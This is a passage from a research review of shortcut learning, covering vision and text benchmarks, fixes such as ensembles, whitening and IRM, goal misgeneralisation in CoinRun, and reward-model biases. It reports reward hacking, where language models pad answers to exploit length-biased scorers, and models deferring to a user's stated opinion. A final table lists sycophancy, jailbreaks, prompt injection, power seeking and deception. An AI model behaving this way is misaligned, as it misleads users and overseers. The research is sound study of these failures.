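Most of the 26.7-point loss probably has another cause. Across all the pictures, the watermark raised the average probability that ResNet-50 gave to "carton" by only 7.6 percentage points. The watermark also covers part of the picture and makes it look unlike the training data. The loss also depends on which characters are used, and was only 6 points with a watermark of the Chinese characters for one to six.

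ImageNet-W measures one of three cues. For texture, Li and colleagues used the accuracy lost on Stylized ImageNet, whose pictures have altered textures. For the background, they compared accuracy on objects in front of backgrounds from their own class and from random classes. They kept ResNet-50's features fixed and retrained the last layer with edited pictures:

| Method | Watermark loss | Texture loss | Background loss |
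|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 25.4 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Edited watermarks | 5.8 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Edited textures | 25.9 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Edited backgrounds | 25.0 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

The researchers count any increase over ERM as a shortcut made worse, but the increases here are at most half a point. Changes in the carton gap are hardly more informative, because ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so a single picture changes the gap by two points. Editing backgrounds raised the gap from 30 to 36 points, a difference of three pictures. UrbanCars provides much stronger evidence that fixes shift a model's reliance from one shortcut to another.

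### The Last Layer Ensemble

Li and colleagues' own method, the Last Layer Ensemble, uses a separate edit for each known shortcut. They suspected that a single classifier would struggle to learn from all the edits at once, because changing a picture's texture, for example, can make its watermark stand out more.

1. For each shortcut, make edited copies of the training pictures in which that cue is changed. On UrbanCars, this means swapping in a background or an object from the other class.
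2. Train one last layer on each kind of edited picture and another on the originals, all using the same features.
3. Train a further classifier to recognise which kind of edit a picture has undergone.
4. For a test picture, combine the last layers' outputs, giving more weight to those that this classifier favours.

On UrbanCars, the method reduced all three gaps to less than 6 points and lowered in-distribution accuracy by only 0.9 points. Group subsampling with both kinds of label produced similar gaps (4.7, 0.3 and 6.3), but it left only 80 training images, and in-distribution accuracy fell to 71.1%.

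Training the Last Layer Ensemble doesn't require labels for each picture's background or object, but someone must know which shortcuts exist and have a way to edit each one, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. They planted both shortcuts in UrbanCars themselves and chose edits to match, so the result shows that the method can handle several known shortcuts together but gives little evidence about unknown ones.

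The benefit seems to depend on how closely the edits match the test. The method reduced the loss by 8.4 points on Stylized ImageNet, which uses the same style transfer as the method's texture edits. On ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions that also tests reliance on texture, the method reduced the loss by only 1.3 points, from 56.2 to 54.9.

### Transfer to unseen shortcuts in SpuriVerse

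Training on many shortcuts might teach a model to avoid shortcuts in general. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested this by asking vision-language models questions about images. (This is not the team behind SubpopBench.) They collected their examples from a model's mistakes instead of planting cues:

1. Ask GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions from existing benchmarks, and keep the 11,225 it gets wrong.
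2. Have GPT-4o pick out the errors that a spurious correlation might explain and name the misleading feature. Human reviewers then check these, which leaves 194.
3. For each question, generate ten images with the misleading feature and ten without it. The correct answer stays the same.
4. Keep the question if at least one of three models scores at least 30 points higher without the feature.

This left 124 types of spurious correlation, each with one original question and ten generated images that contain the misleading feature. In one example, a person holds an umbrella in bright sunshine, and a model may say the weather is rainy.

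The researchers tested 15 models, including GPT-4o and o3, which newer models have since overtaken. The best score on the original questions was 35.0%, below the 40.7% expected from random guessing. (An earlier version by Yang and colleagues reported a best score of 37.1% in its abstract and 37.9% in its table.) GPT-4o had already answered every question wrongly, so these scores do not measure how often shortcuts mislead models in general. On the generated images, the models scored between 24% and 50%, compared with 68% to 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks.

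For the transfer test, Yang and colleagues split the data by type of correlation, with 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. If the umbrella question was in the training set, no version of it appeared in the test set. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different kinds of question. The table shows the models' accuracy on unseen types of correlation and on ordinary questions.

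| Fine-tuned on | Llama, unseen types | Llama, ordinary | Qwen, unseen types | Qwen, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Ordinary questions | 48.8 | 71.2 | 34.4 | 79.8 |
| Original misleading questions | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
| Generated misleading images | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Generated and ordinary together | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Fine-tuning on the generated images raised Qwen's accuracy on unseen types from 35.2% to 78.4%. The test has only about 25 types, so one original question accounts for 4 points, but a 43-point gain is far too large to be due to chance on so small a test. Ordinary accuracy fell by 14 points for Qwen and 17 for Llama. Fine-tuning on ordinary questions lowered it by about 2 points or less for each model, so fine-tuning in itself does not explain the larger drops.

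Yang and colleagues conclude that the models learned to use the whole scene, and that part of their earlier accuracy on ordinary questions had come from shortcuts. A less favorable explanation is that the models learned to reject the most obvious answer, because it was wrong in every training example. If every question has either two or four options, the rate for random guessing implies that roughly 60% have two, and on those a model that rejects a wrong first choice is always right. Rejecting the obvious answer would also lower accuracy on ordinary questions, where that answer is usually correct. Forbidding a network's first choice had much the same effect on VQA-CP. Testing the fine-tuned models on the generated images without the misleading feature would help decide between the two explanations, because the obvious answer should be right for those images.

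Prompting had a smaller benefit but reduced accuracy on ordinary questions much less. When Yang and colleagues told GPT-4o to describe possible spurious features and then answer without relying on them, its accuracy on the original questions rose from 16.1% to 41.9%, while its accuracy on ordinary questions fell by only 2 points. With the same prompt, Llama and Qwen each gained about 14 points on the original questions, and neither lost as much as a point on ordinary ones.

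### Cues that the method's authors did not choose

Alavi's experiments give less reason to expect transfer. He added eight artificial cues, such as a tint and a coloured border, to small pictures of cats and dogs, and randomised four of the cues while training a network. Accuracy fell by 42 points on pictures where only cues from the other four were misleading. A test limited to the four randomised cues would not have revealed this drop.

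A test of a fix should therefore include cues that its developers did not choose and could not prepare for. Someone else could plant these cues after the method and its settings are final, or collect them from a model's errors, as in SpuriVerse. Similarly, many defences against adversarially altered images lost their reported robustness once researchers tailored tests to them.

Researchers should also report results for every combination of cues. On UrbanCars, the object gap alone made background balancing look harmful, and worst-group accuracy alone would have hidden the 30-point loss on pictures with an unusual object.

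Changing one cue at a time and counting changed answers can miss shortcuts. In Alavi's pictures with eight cues, when he changed one, the other seven usually kept the network's answer the same, and the test found no shortcuts in three of five runs. Measuring how far the network's score moved, even when its answer stayed the same, revealed all eight. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* warns that, when a dataset contains several shortcuts, its measure of how readily a network learns a feature can also miss the one that the network learns later.

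## Fixes for large pretrained models

Researchers know how many training images in Waterbirds show a waterbird on land, but nobody has such counts for the data behind today's large models. CLIP, a vision-language model that OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images that the company has not published, and some of its successors learned from billions. Even public web data lack the group labels that methods such as Group DRO need. Because benchmarks are also on the web, a model's training data may include the test items.

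### Size and shortcuts in 194 models

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 public vision-language models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). These models turn images and texts into vectors, which point in similar directions if the image and text match. The models can therefore classify pictures without further training, which is known as zero-shot use. For UrbanCars, the researchers compared each picture with descriptions such as "a photo of a pickup car" and "a photo of a sedan car" and took the closest match.

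The table shows how well a model's size and the size of its training data predict its scores, as rank correlations.

| | ImageNet, accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

ImageNet accuracy also correlates only weakly with worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars (0.27). Two models with about 83% accuracy on ImageNet scored 86.4% and 31.2% on the worst group of UrbanCars.

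Larger models are often trained on more data, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. The larger model did better on ImageNet in 25 of 26 comparisons. On UrbanCars, its worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average, but individual results ranged from a loss of 48 points to a gain of 35. The average loss comes entirely from Google's SigLIP models, which lost an average of 15 points over nine comparisons. In the other 17, the larger model gained an average of 1.5 points. These results suggest that increasing model size doesn't reliably improve worst-group accuracy, though they are only weak evidence that it reduces it.

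The correlation of 0.05 also depends on the wording of the descriptions. With 80 general-purpose templates it rose to 0.19, which is still weak but, with 194 models, unlikely to be due to chance. The correlation with the amount of training data was 0.49.

The researchers also credit careful selection of training data with a gain of up to 25 points on UrbanCars, based on comparing models trained on DFNDR-2B (78.7%) with models trained on the unfiltered CommonCrawl-2.5B (54.1%). Filtering alone probably explains much less of that gain. Models trained on DFN-2B, which comes from the same kind of filter without DFNDR-2B's further processing, averaged only 62.8%. Models trained on the filtered DataComp-1B and the unfiltered CommonPool-1B both averaged 62.0%.

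The networks that Li and colleagues tested could learn the link between car and background from the UrbanCars training pictures. The 194 models never trained on those pictures, so the test can only detect links they had already learned from the web. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 on pictures where background and object both matched the car, but 0.16 where neither did. This is some sign of such links, as it would fit with larger models making more use of the surroundings.

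*From What to How* (2025), however, used a different test and found that larger CLIP models were consistently better at separating true members of an ImageNet class from images that merely share a spurious feature with it.

### Animals in unusual places

Wang and colleagues argued in 2024 that a benchmark built around the errors of ImageNet classifiers may miss the shortcuts that CLIP learned from the web. They introduced CounterAnimal to expose weaknesses of CLIP that earlier tests had missed. According to *SwordBench* (2026), the dataset contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal from the iNaturalist app. One part shows the animals in their usual habitat, and the other shows them against unusual backgrounds, such as polar bears on grass.

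Every CLIP model tested in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) lost more than 5 points on the unusual part. It is less certain that the background causes this drop, because nobody controlled for other differences between the two sets of photographs. The same paper applied a method that treats objects separately from their surroundings, but this hardly changed the losses of two large models, which were about 10 and 6 points. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes most of the drop to changes in viewpoint and scale and to confusion between similar species.

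These objections make CounterAnimal a less convincing measure of reliance on backgrounds, but they don't weaken the argument for testing models on shortcuts those models have learned, as Yang and colleagues did with SpuriVerse.

### Waterbirds without exceptions

Pretraining on vast amounts of data does not remove the failure that Waterbirds tests for. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, found that a standard CLIP model used zero-shot had a worst-group accuracy of 51.3%. A linear classifier they trained on CLIP's features scored 61.6% when backgrounds matched the birds in 95% of the training pictures and 24.5% when backgrounds matched in every picture.

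Most fixes fail when the training data contain no examples that break the spurious correlation. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026), removing the two minority groups from the training data cut the worst-group accuracy of Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) from 90.7% to 15.1%. Zaazou and Thomas were, to their knowledge, the first to exceed 90% under this condition. Their method relies on the observation that a vision-language model's vector for a scene is close to the sum of its vectors for the object and the background.

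1. Cut out a bird and paste it onto ten random backgrounds.
2. Average the model's vectors for the ten pictures. The bird's contribution stays the same while the backgrounds tend to average out, which leaves an "anchor" for that bird.
3. Train the model so that its vector for the bird on any background points in the direction of the anchor.
4. Freeze the model and train a linear classifier on Waterbirds in the ordinary way.

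The control in the next table was trained on the same pasted pictures, but only to classify them as waterbirds or landbirds. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

| Method | CLIP, 95% match | CLIP, 100% match | SigLIP 2, 95% match | SigLIP 2, 100% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original features | 61.6 | 24.5 | 67.4 | 21.9 |
| DFR | 91.3 | Not run | 92.2 | Not run |
| Control | 82.7 | 71.4 | 88.3 | 76.8 |
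| Anchor method | 92.1 | 91.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |

The claim that the method needs no minority examples is true only of the Waterbirds training set. The extra pretraining used about 5,000 birds from CUB and backgrounds from Places365, the same sources used to make Waterbirds. Zaazou and Thomas excluded every bird in the Waterbirds validation and test sets, but a waterbird on a random background still breaks the link between bird and background, as a minority example would. For CLIP, the control achieved 47 of the 67 points gained under a perfect correlation, so most of the improvement may come from the pictures rather than the anchors.

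The anchors still seem to help. Across four versions of CLIP with different pretraining data, the control ranged from 64% to 87%, while the anchor method stayed above 91%. On photographs of vehicles in NICO++, it also raised worst-group accuracy at telling cars from trucks by 30 points, although the extra pretraining had included no trucks. However, the user has to know that the background is the problem and be able to cut objects out of it. The method can't be applied to CelebA, because gender is not a separate part of the picture. The method also makes the model worse at recognising scenes.

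Researchers can still use Waterbirds to show that a model relies on backgrounds, as CLIP does, but it is now less useful for ranking fixes. On the 95% version, DFR and the anchor method differ by only about a point, roughly as much as scores vary between training runs. On the 100% version, a high score no longer shows that a method needs no exceptions to learn from, unless one also knows which pictures the model was pretrained on.

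*Label-Free Mitigation of Spurious Correlations in VLMs Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Yalavarthi, Ratha and Govindaraju, 2026) introduces DIAL, a method that uses no extra images and no labels. It relies on a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites a vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. DIAL finds the directions that go with a spurious feature, such as "male", and subtracts them from images that lie unusually far from the rest of their predicted class. A variant called DIAL+ also looks for the spurious features itself. On CelebA, DIAL raised the worst-group accuracy of a large CLIP model from 73.4% to 85.2%, and DIAL+ did about as well. When Zaazou and Thomas ran DIAL on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose less, from 51.3% to 59.7%.

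### Word overlap and memorised test items

The best-known test of shortcuts in text is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen published in 2019. It tests whether a model labels one sentence as following from another just because they share words. In every pair, all the words of the second sentence occur in the first, but in half of the pairs the second does not follow from the first. Models of the time, including BERT, usually got those pairs wrong.

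A good score on an old test like this is harder to interpret for a current language model, which may have read the test. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, looked for a way to tell the two explanations apart. They deleted all the nouns from test items, which often leaves too little for a person to work with, and calculated how much of a model's advantage over guessing remained:

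share kept = (accuracy without nouns − chance) / (accuracy with nouns − chance)

On MultiNLI, seven language models and an older fine-tuned network kept between 36% and 72%. On ANLI, whose writers tried to fool strong models and so left fewer cues, all but one of these systems kept 14% to 29%. The exception, Grok 4.7, reasons before it answers and kept about as much on ANLI (38%) as on MultiNLI (43%).

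If models kept their accuracy by remembering test items, the deletions should reduce accuracy less on items in their training data. The researchers could check this for the OLMo models, whose training data is public. The data contained the first sentences of 21% of MultiNLI items and 72% of items in ANLI's first round, the opposite of what memorisation would predict. The researchers also compared items found in the data with the rest and saw no consistent difference.

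Their best evidence comes from 368 new items that no model could have seen. The first sentence of each item comes from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two language models wrote most of the second sentences, either in the style of MultiNLI or with instructions to avoid its known cues, such as negation in contradictions. When the researchers removed the nouns, all eight language models kept more of their advantage on the MultiNLI-style items than on the items written to avoid the cues. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, kept 72% on the MultiNLI-style items and 47% on the others. When the researchers left only nouns and verbs, which removes words like "not" and "never", the order reversed, and Qwen3.8-27B kept 49% on the MultiNLI-style items and 71% on the others.

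This is good evidence that models can exploit MultiNLI's cues without having memorized its items, but not that they rely on those cues when the sentences are intact. The models were right on 93% to 98% of intact items without cues, so they can evidently do the task without them. Removing the nouns forces the models to guess, and the cues may matter only then. The new items are also weaker evidence because one volunteer checked most of them and the sentences without cues tend to be longer.

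Background knowledge can also keep scores high. On yes-or-no questions from BioASQ, a biomedical benchmark, models kept 64% to 89% of their advantage when researchers removed all the evidence, most likely because they had already learned many of the answers.

*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) removed training images that closely resembled the test images and measured how much CLIP's performance fell. The largest relative drop across six ImageNet tests was 11%, on sketches. Similar training images therefore explain part of CLIP's performance on these tests, but not most of it.

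### IRM on text shortcuts

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) doesn't require anyone to name the shortcut, which could make it attractive for text. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) tested it on book reviews, news articles and film plots. They created shortcuts by inserting words that depended on the label, by inserting words that shared a hidden cause with the label, and by selecting examples in which a feature and the label agreed. Each shortcut was more strongly correlated with the label in one training environment than in the other, and the correlation was reversed in the test data.

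IRM beat ordinary training (ERM) in all nine cases, by 7 to 58 points. When film plots contained label-dependent words, for example, accuracy rose from 14.7% to 72.8%. On data like the training data, however, IRM was 2 to 12 points worse, as expected, because it gives up a cue that is useful there.

The researchers also used a natural correlation between gender and profession in online biographies. They sampled the biographies so that the person's gender was the usual one for the profession in 99% of cases in one environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the correlation in the test. Average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 43.4% with ERM and 78.8% with IRM.

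These results are much better than IRM's record on DomainBed, but the conditions were close to those in which IRM should work in theory. The researchers froze DistilBERT, a small language model, and trained only a linear layer on top. According to Rosenfeld and colleagues, linear IRM needs more environments than there are spurious features. The researchers used two environments and one deliberate shortcut, and made sure that the shortcut's strength varied between them. In earlier work that they cite, IRM helped little when the environments were MultiNLI's genres. Web data rarely come divided into environments that expose a particular shortcut.

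The penalty weight λ is also hard to choose when the shortcut has some meaning of its own. In one test, researchers added Morgan Freeman's name to positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's to negative ones. A misleading name lowered ERM's accuracy by 18.6 points. With λ = 10, the drop was 14.6 points and overall test accuracy rose from 73.9% to 74.5%. With λ = 100, the drop was 4.9 points, but overall accuracy fell to 70.4%.

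### Averaging over edited copies

Most users of a large language model can't retrain it. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (Matton, Picard and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes correcting the model's predictions without changing the model. For example, a model might rely on gender when it has to tell attorneys from paralegals by their biographies.

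1. Have another model rewrite the biography once as a man's and once as a woman's, with everything else unchanged.
2. Ask the original model how likely "attorney" is for each version.
3. Take a weighted average of the answers:

   prediction = Σ wₛ × P(attorney | biography with gender s)

If the weights don't depend on the gender in the original text, neither does the prediction. To find the best weights, Matton and colleagues assume that the edits are perfect, that the model has learned the exact probabilities in its training data, and that gender and the rest of the text are unrelated within each profession. The shortcut then shifts the model's log-odds by a fixed amount:

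log-odds for version s = correct log-odds + log [ P(s | attorney) / P(s | paralegal) ]

Suppose 95% of the attorneys in the training data were men, 95% of the paralegals were women, and the rest of a biography makes "attorney" 90% likely. The model will give "attorney" a probability of 99% if the biography describes a man and 32% if it describes a woman. The plain average is 66%, which is too close to 50%. The best weights are the probabilities of each gender given the rest of the text, here 86% and 14%, which give the correct 90%. Matton and colleagues prove that fixed weights always rank examples correctly, even though the probabilities are wrong.

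The best weights depend on the training data, which the user can't see. One way to estimate them is to ask how probable the language model finds each version as a piece of text. This works only if the model's sense of which texts are likely reflects the same data as its answers. A procedure called Select-CTTA looks for signs of trouble in unlabelled examples and uses equal weights unless three conditions hold:

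- Changing the shortcut shifts the model's log-odds by at least 0.5 on average.
- No value of the shortcut typically receives more than 80% of the weight.
- The estimated weights and the model's answers link the shortcut to the label in the same direction, with a rank correlation of at least 0.5.

The researchers tested six open models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks: choosing between attorney and paralegal, and grading solutions to maths problems. In the grading task, the shortcut was a sentence such as "I think this solution is correct". They fine-tuned the models on data with a 95% correlation between shortcut and label, then reversed the correlation in the test data. They also tested the models without fine-tuning. The table gives the AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

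| Method | Maths, fine-tuned | Occupation, fine-tuned | Maths, not fine-tuned | Occupation, not fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.113 | 0.762 |
| Shortcut deleted from the text | 0.659 | 0.919 | 0.619 | 0.785 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.609 | 0.792 |
| Estimated weights | 0.745 | 0.930 | 0.621 | 0.793 |
| Select-CTTA | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.609 | 0.792 |
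| Training on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 | Not applicable | Not applicable |

The third column shows that the models deferred to the user's opinion even though the researchers had not trained them to. Correction removed most of this effect but couldn't make the models good at grading maths. An AUC of about 0.6 is only slightly better than guessing.

These fine-tuned models had learned to predict both the whole text and the label. When the researchers trained them on the labels alone, the estimated weights did worse than equal weights (0.814 against 0.945 on occupation), and Select-CTTA correctly switched to equal weights. This supports the explanation of when the estimated weights should work.

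Deleting the shortcut did almost as well as averaging in most comparisons. Averaging with equal weights gave more trustworthy probabilities than deletion on the maths task, but deletion gave better ones for the fine-tuned models on the occupation task. Both methods require the user to know what the shortcut is. Averaging also takes several queries per example, and estimating the weights requires token probabilities that many commercial models don't provide.

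### Whitening before a linear probe

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, propose a fix that requires no knowledge of the shortcut. It applies when someone trains a linear classifier on a network's activations, as in DFR. Such training usually includes a penalty on large weights, and the penalty favours features that vary a lot. If one feature has 100 times the variance of another, it needs only a tenth of the weight to have the same typical effect on the answer, so it incurs a hundredth of the penalty:

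penalty ∝ Σ (effect of direction k)² / (variance of direction k)

Whitening removes this advantage. The researcher subtracts the average from the activations, finds directions in which they are uncorrelated, and rescales each direction to a variance of 1. Directions that hardly varied can then contain mostly magnified noise, so Holstege and colleagues use an adjusted estimate of the variances.

They first tested the method on a toy problem like that of Youbi Idrissi and colleagues. With fewer noise features than examples, whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy on every group. Their theorem covers the harder case, where noise features outnumber examples. With their settings, it implies that in very large samples the classifier weights the core feature about 46 times as heavily as the spurious one, after adjusting for the spurious feature's larger scale.

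The experiments on real benchmarks used a ResNet-50 for images and BERT for text. Whitening raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points and also helped on CelebA. Rescaling each activation without removing the correlations between activations scored 23.6 points lower than whitening on Waterbirds. On MultiNLI, whitening made no significant difference.

The researchers also measured which directions the classifier relied on, which helps explain the MultiNLI result. Whitening reduced the classifier's reliance on high-variance directions on all three datasets, so it worked as intended even on MultiNLI. It probably failed to help there because negation words are not a high-variance feature. Whitening rests on the assumption that spurious features vary more than core ones, and it could do harm where the reverse is true.

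Whitening also improved DFR on Waterbirds, but not significantly on the other two datasets. Researchers often use linear probes to detect features such as lying in current language models, which are far larger than ResNet-50 and BERT. The 2026 study that ranked text features by strength found these probes often pick up the wrong feature. Repeating its contests with whitened activations would be a good test of whitening, because the original results already show which feature wins without it.

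## Reward models and agents that learn the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning (RL), a program called an agent learns from rewards rather than labelled examples of the right action. It tries actions, receives a reward when the result is good, and learns to repeat what earned the reward. Like a classifier, it can learn a shortcut, but the consequences may be worse because it may skilfully pursue something its designers did not want. Langosco, Koch and colleagues produced this failure, called goal misgeneralisation, in several simple games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They distinguish it from a loss of skill, in which an agent in unfamiliar surroundings gets stuck or dies.

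### CoinRun

Their best-known example is CoinRun, a video game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. Only the coin earns a reward. The game can generate any number of levels, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a few of them. But "get the coin" and "reach the end" earn the same reward in every level, so the agent can't learn from the training data which goal is right.

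When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places in the test levels, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end. They then trained other agents with the coin placed at random in some of the training levels. Randomising the coin's position in 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. Because the game can generate unlimited levels, 2% can mean thousands of exceptions, too many to memorise easily.

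Spreading the coins over only part of the level may be enough. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. A similar change worked less well in a maze game where the agent was supposed to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in one corner, and the agent kept relying on the cheese's usual location until the region was quite large.

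Each CoinRun training level ended at a wall as well as a coin, so it is not obvious which the agent had learned to pursue. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. Yet the critic, a part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no measurable difference to them. The critic and the part that chooses actions had apparently learned different shortcuts.

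### Claims to have solved CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, say that their agent, ACE, solves this task without new reward information. It works as follows.

1. Train an agent on levels with the coin at the end.
2. Let it explore 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without any reward, and save the images from the first 50 time steps.
3. Use these images to form two hypotheses about what earns the reward. Here they were "reach the end" and "get the coin".
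4. Show a person an image that fits each hypothesis, and ask which is right.
5. Train the agent on the new levels for another 100,000 steps, using the chosen hypothesis as the reward.

The table shows how often each agent got the coin in 50,000 test levels.

| Agent | Coins collected |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves and jumps | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, pursuing both hypotheses without a human choice | 65.4% |
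| ACE, with a human choice | 71.7% |

ACE seems to pursue the coin, and in one example it turns back for a coin it has passed. But the person's choice gives it information about the reward, even if only one bit. Lee, Yao and Finn used a similar method, with unlabelled test data and a few human judgements to choose between rules. ACE also trained on the new kind of level, which the standard agent did not, so some of its gain could come from that training.

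Armstrong and colleagues describe the result as a more than fourfold improvement because they count only coins beyond the 55.5% that random rightward movement collects. ACE still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Training an agent with the true reward on randomly placed coins would show how many of those levels were too hard. The researchers tested ACE only on CoinRun, and the algorithm is proprietary.

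In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let the agent ask an expert what to do when it seemed uncertain. The expert was another agent, trained on levels with randomly placed coins. Asking for help always improved the results. However, asking at random times worked better than asking when the agent was uncertain about its choices, and about as well as asking when a detector flagged unusual images, so the gain came from the expert's knowledge rather than from recognising when to ask. The original agent mostly asked after it had reached the far wall, when it had already missed the coin.

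Trinh and colleagues also trained a program on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. Given the game's images, it asked 11.4% of the time with a coin present and never without one. Given only the agent's internal features, it asked more often without a coin (13.4%) than with one (6.1%). The researchers conclude that the agent's features probably do not represent the coin. If so, retraining the last layer, which worked well on Waterbirds, would not help here. These experiments were also limited to CoinRun.

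A more general approach is to search for the levels that expose a shortcut. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, define an agent's regret in a level as

regret = best possible reward − reward the agent gets

Suppose a mouse has learned to run to one corner of a maze, but the cheese is somewhere else in 1% of training mazes. If the mouse gets nothing in those mazes, its average regret is only 1% of the maximum reward, and training may stop before correcting this behavior. In minimax regret training, an adversary picks the mazes where regret is highest, so the mouse would mostly see mazes where the cheese is not in that corner.

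The researchers prove that an agent close to the best possible score on this objective must also do nearly as well as possible in any mixture of levels the adversary could have chosen. This guarantee doesn't extend to an agent close to the best average reward. The method resembles Group DRO, but nobody has to label the groups or know the shortcut. The simulator must be able to produce the revealing levels, and the reward must be correct in them. In grid-world games, existing algorithms of this kind were less prone to goal misgeneralisation than ordinary training, but they still sometimes failed.

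### Reward models that prefer length and style

No simple rule can reward a language model for a helpful answer. Developers therefore often collect people's choices between pairs of answers and train a reward model to predict them. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) gives the usual formula:

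probability that people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 = σ(r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores and σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). Equal scores mean a probability of 50%, and a lead of one point means 73%.

The training data record which answer people preferred but not why. If people tend to choose longer answers because these are often more thorough, the reward model can learn to reward length itself. If it adds 0.2 points per 100 words, for example, 500 words of padding would raise an answer's score by one point. The same paper studies preferences for length, many paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type and words repeated from the question, most of which a program can measure by counting characters or symbols.

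A shortcut can do more damage in a reward model than in an ordinary classifier, because a language model in training changes its answers to get higher scores, while the photographs given to a bird classifier stay the same. If the reward model favors long answers, the language model may learn to pad its answers more easily than to make them accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies even a slight preference for length in the human data.

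*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes several earlier fixes for length bias: balancing the data by length, penalising long answers, or splitting the score into quality and length parts and discarding the length part. Most such methods target one known bias, which may let others grow, as on UrbanCars. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting for length is most likely to shift a reward model towards sycophancy or a confident tone. A correction can also fail to reduce the bias it targets. In one case in *One Bias After Another* (2026), the rank correlation that measures length bias rose from 0.37 to 0.44 after correction, and in three others it rose by less than 0.04.

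Two recent fixes are meant to teach reward models the difference between quality and style more generally. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds pairs of answers that the reward model should score equally. For some pairs, a language model rewrites the worse answer to match the better one in substance while keeping the worse answer's style. In others, both answers are irrelevant to the question, so style should not affect their scores. The paper acknowledges that changing an answer's substance can also change its style, which would make the pairs imperfect.

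*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) introduces CausalRM, a reward model that separates the features that should affect the score from those that should not. The researchers sorted mathematical answers by length and compared average scores. Other reward models strongly favoured shorter answers, while CausalRM's scores depended much less on length. This result is hard to interpret unless correct and incorrect answers are equally long. If hard problems lead to both longer answers and more mistakes, a good reward model should give longer answers lower scores on average. The researchers also reported that CausalRM was less sensitive to sycophancy in a test that used deliberately altered training data.

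Neither measurement shows whether the improvement lasts once researchers train a language model against the corrected scorer, because the model may learn to exploit another bias in the scorer that nobody thought to measure. To test this, researchers would have to train one copy of the model against the original scorer and another against the corrected one, then have people judge the answers with length held equal.

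### Fixes found by automated researchers

AI systems now search for ways to fix the behaviour of language models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 developed training methods for ten failures. The agents knew which benchmarks would determine their score, but they never saw the test questions and were not told which benchmark the researchers had held out.

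| Failure | Unwanted behaviour | Scored on | Held-out test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Giving in to a user's stated belief | Answers, feedback, personal disputes | False assumptions over several turns |
| Jailbreaks | Obeying a disguised harmful request | Added text, role-play, rewording | A new kind of jailbreak |
| Prompt injection | Obeying instructions hidden in data | Hijacking and extraction attacks | An agent that uses tools |
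| Power seeking | Harmful or covert acts for needless advantage | Text games, tests of instrumental goals | Other text games |
| Deception | Contradicting its own belief under pressure | Known facts, continuations, disinformation | New incentives to deceive |
| Hallucination | Claims that a source does not support | Answers and claims checked against sources | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Content that depends on a person's group | Reference letters, biographies, stereotypes | Scenes with new occupations |
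| Privacy violation | Improper use of personal information | Three privacy benchmarks | Cases under the EU's data protection law |
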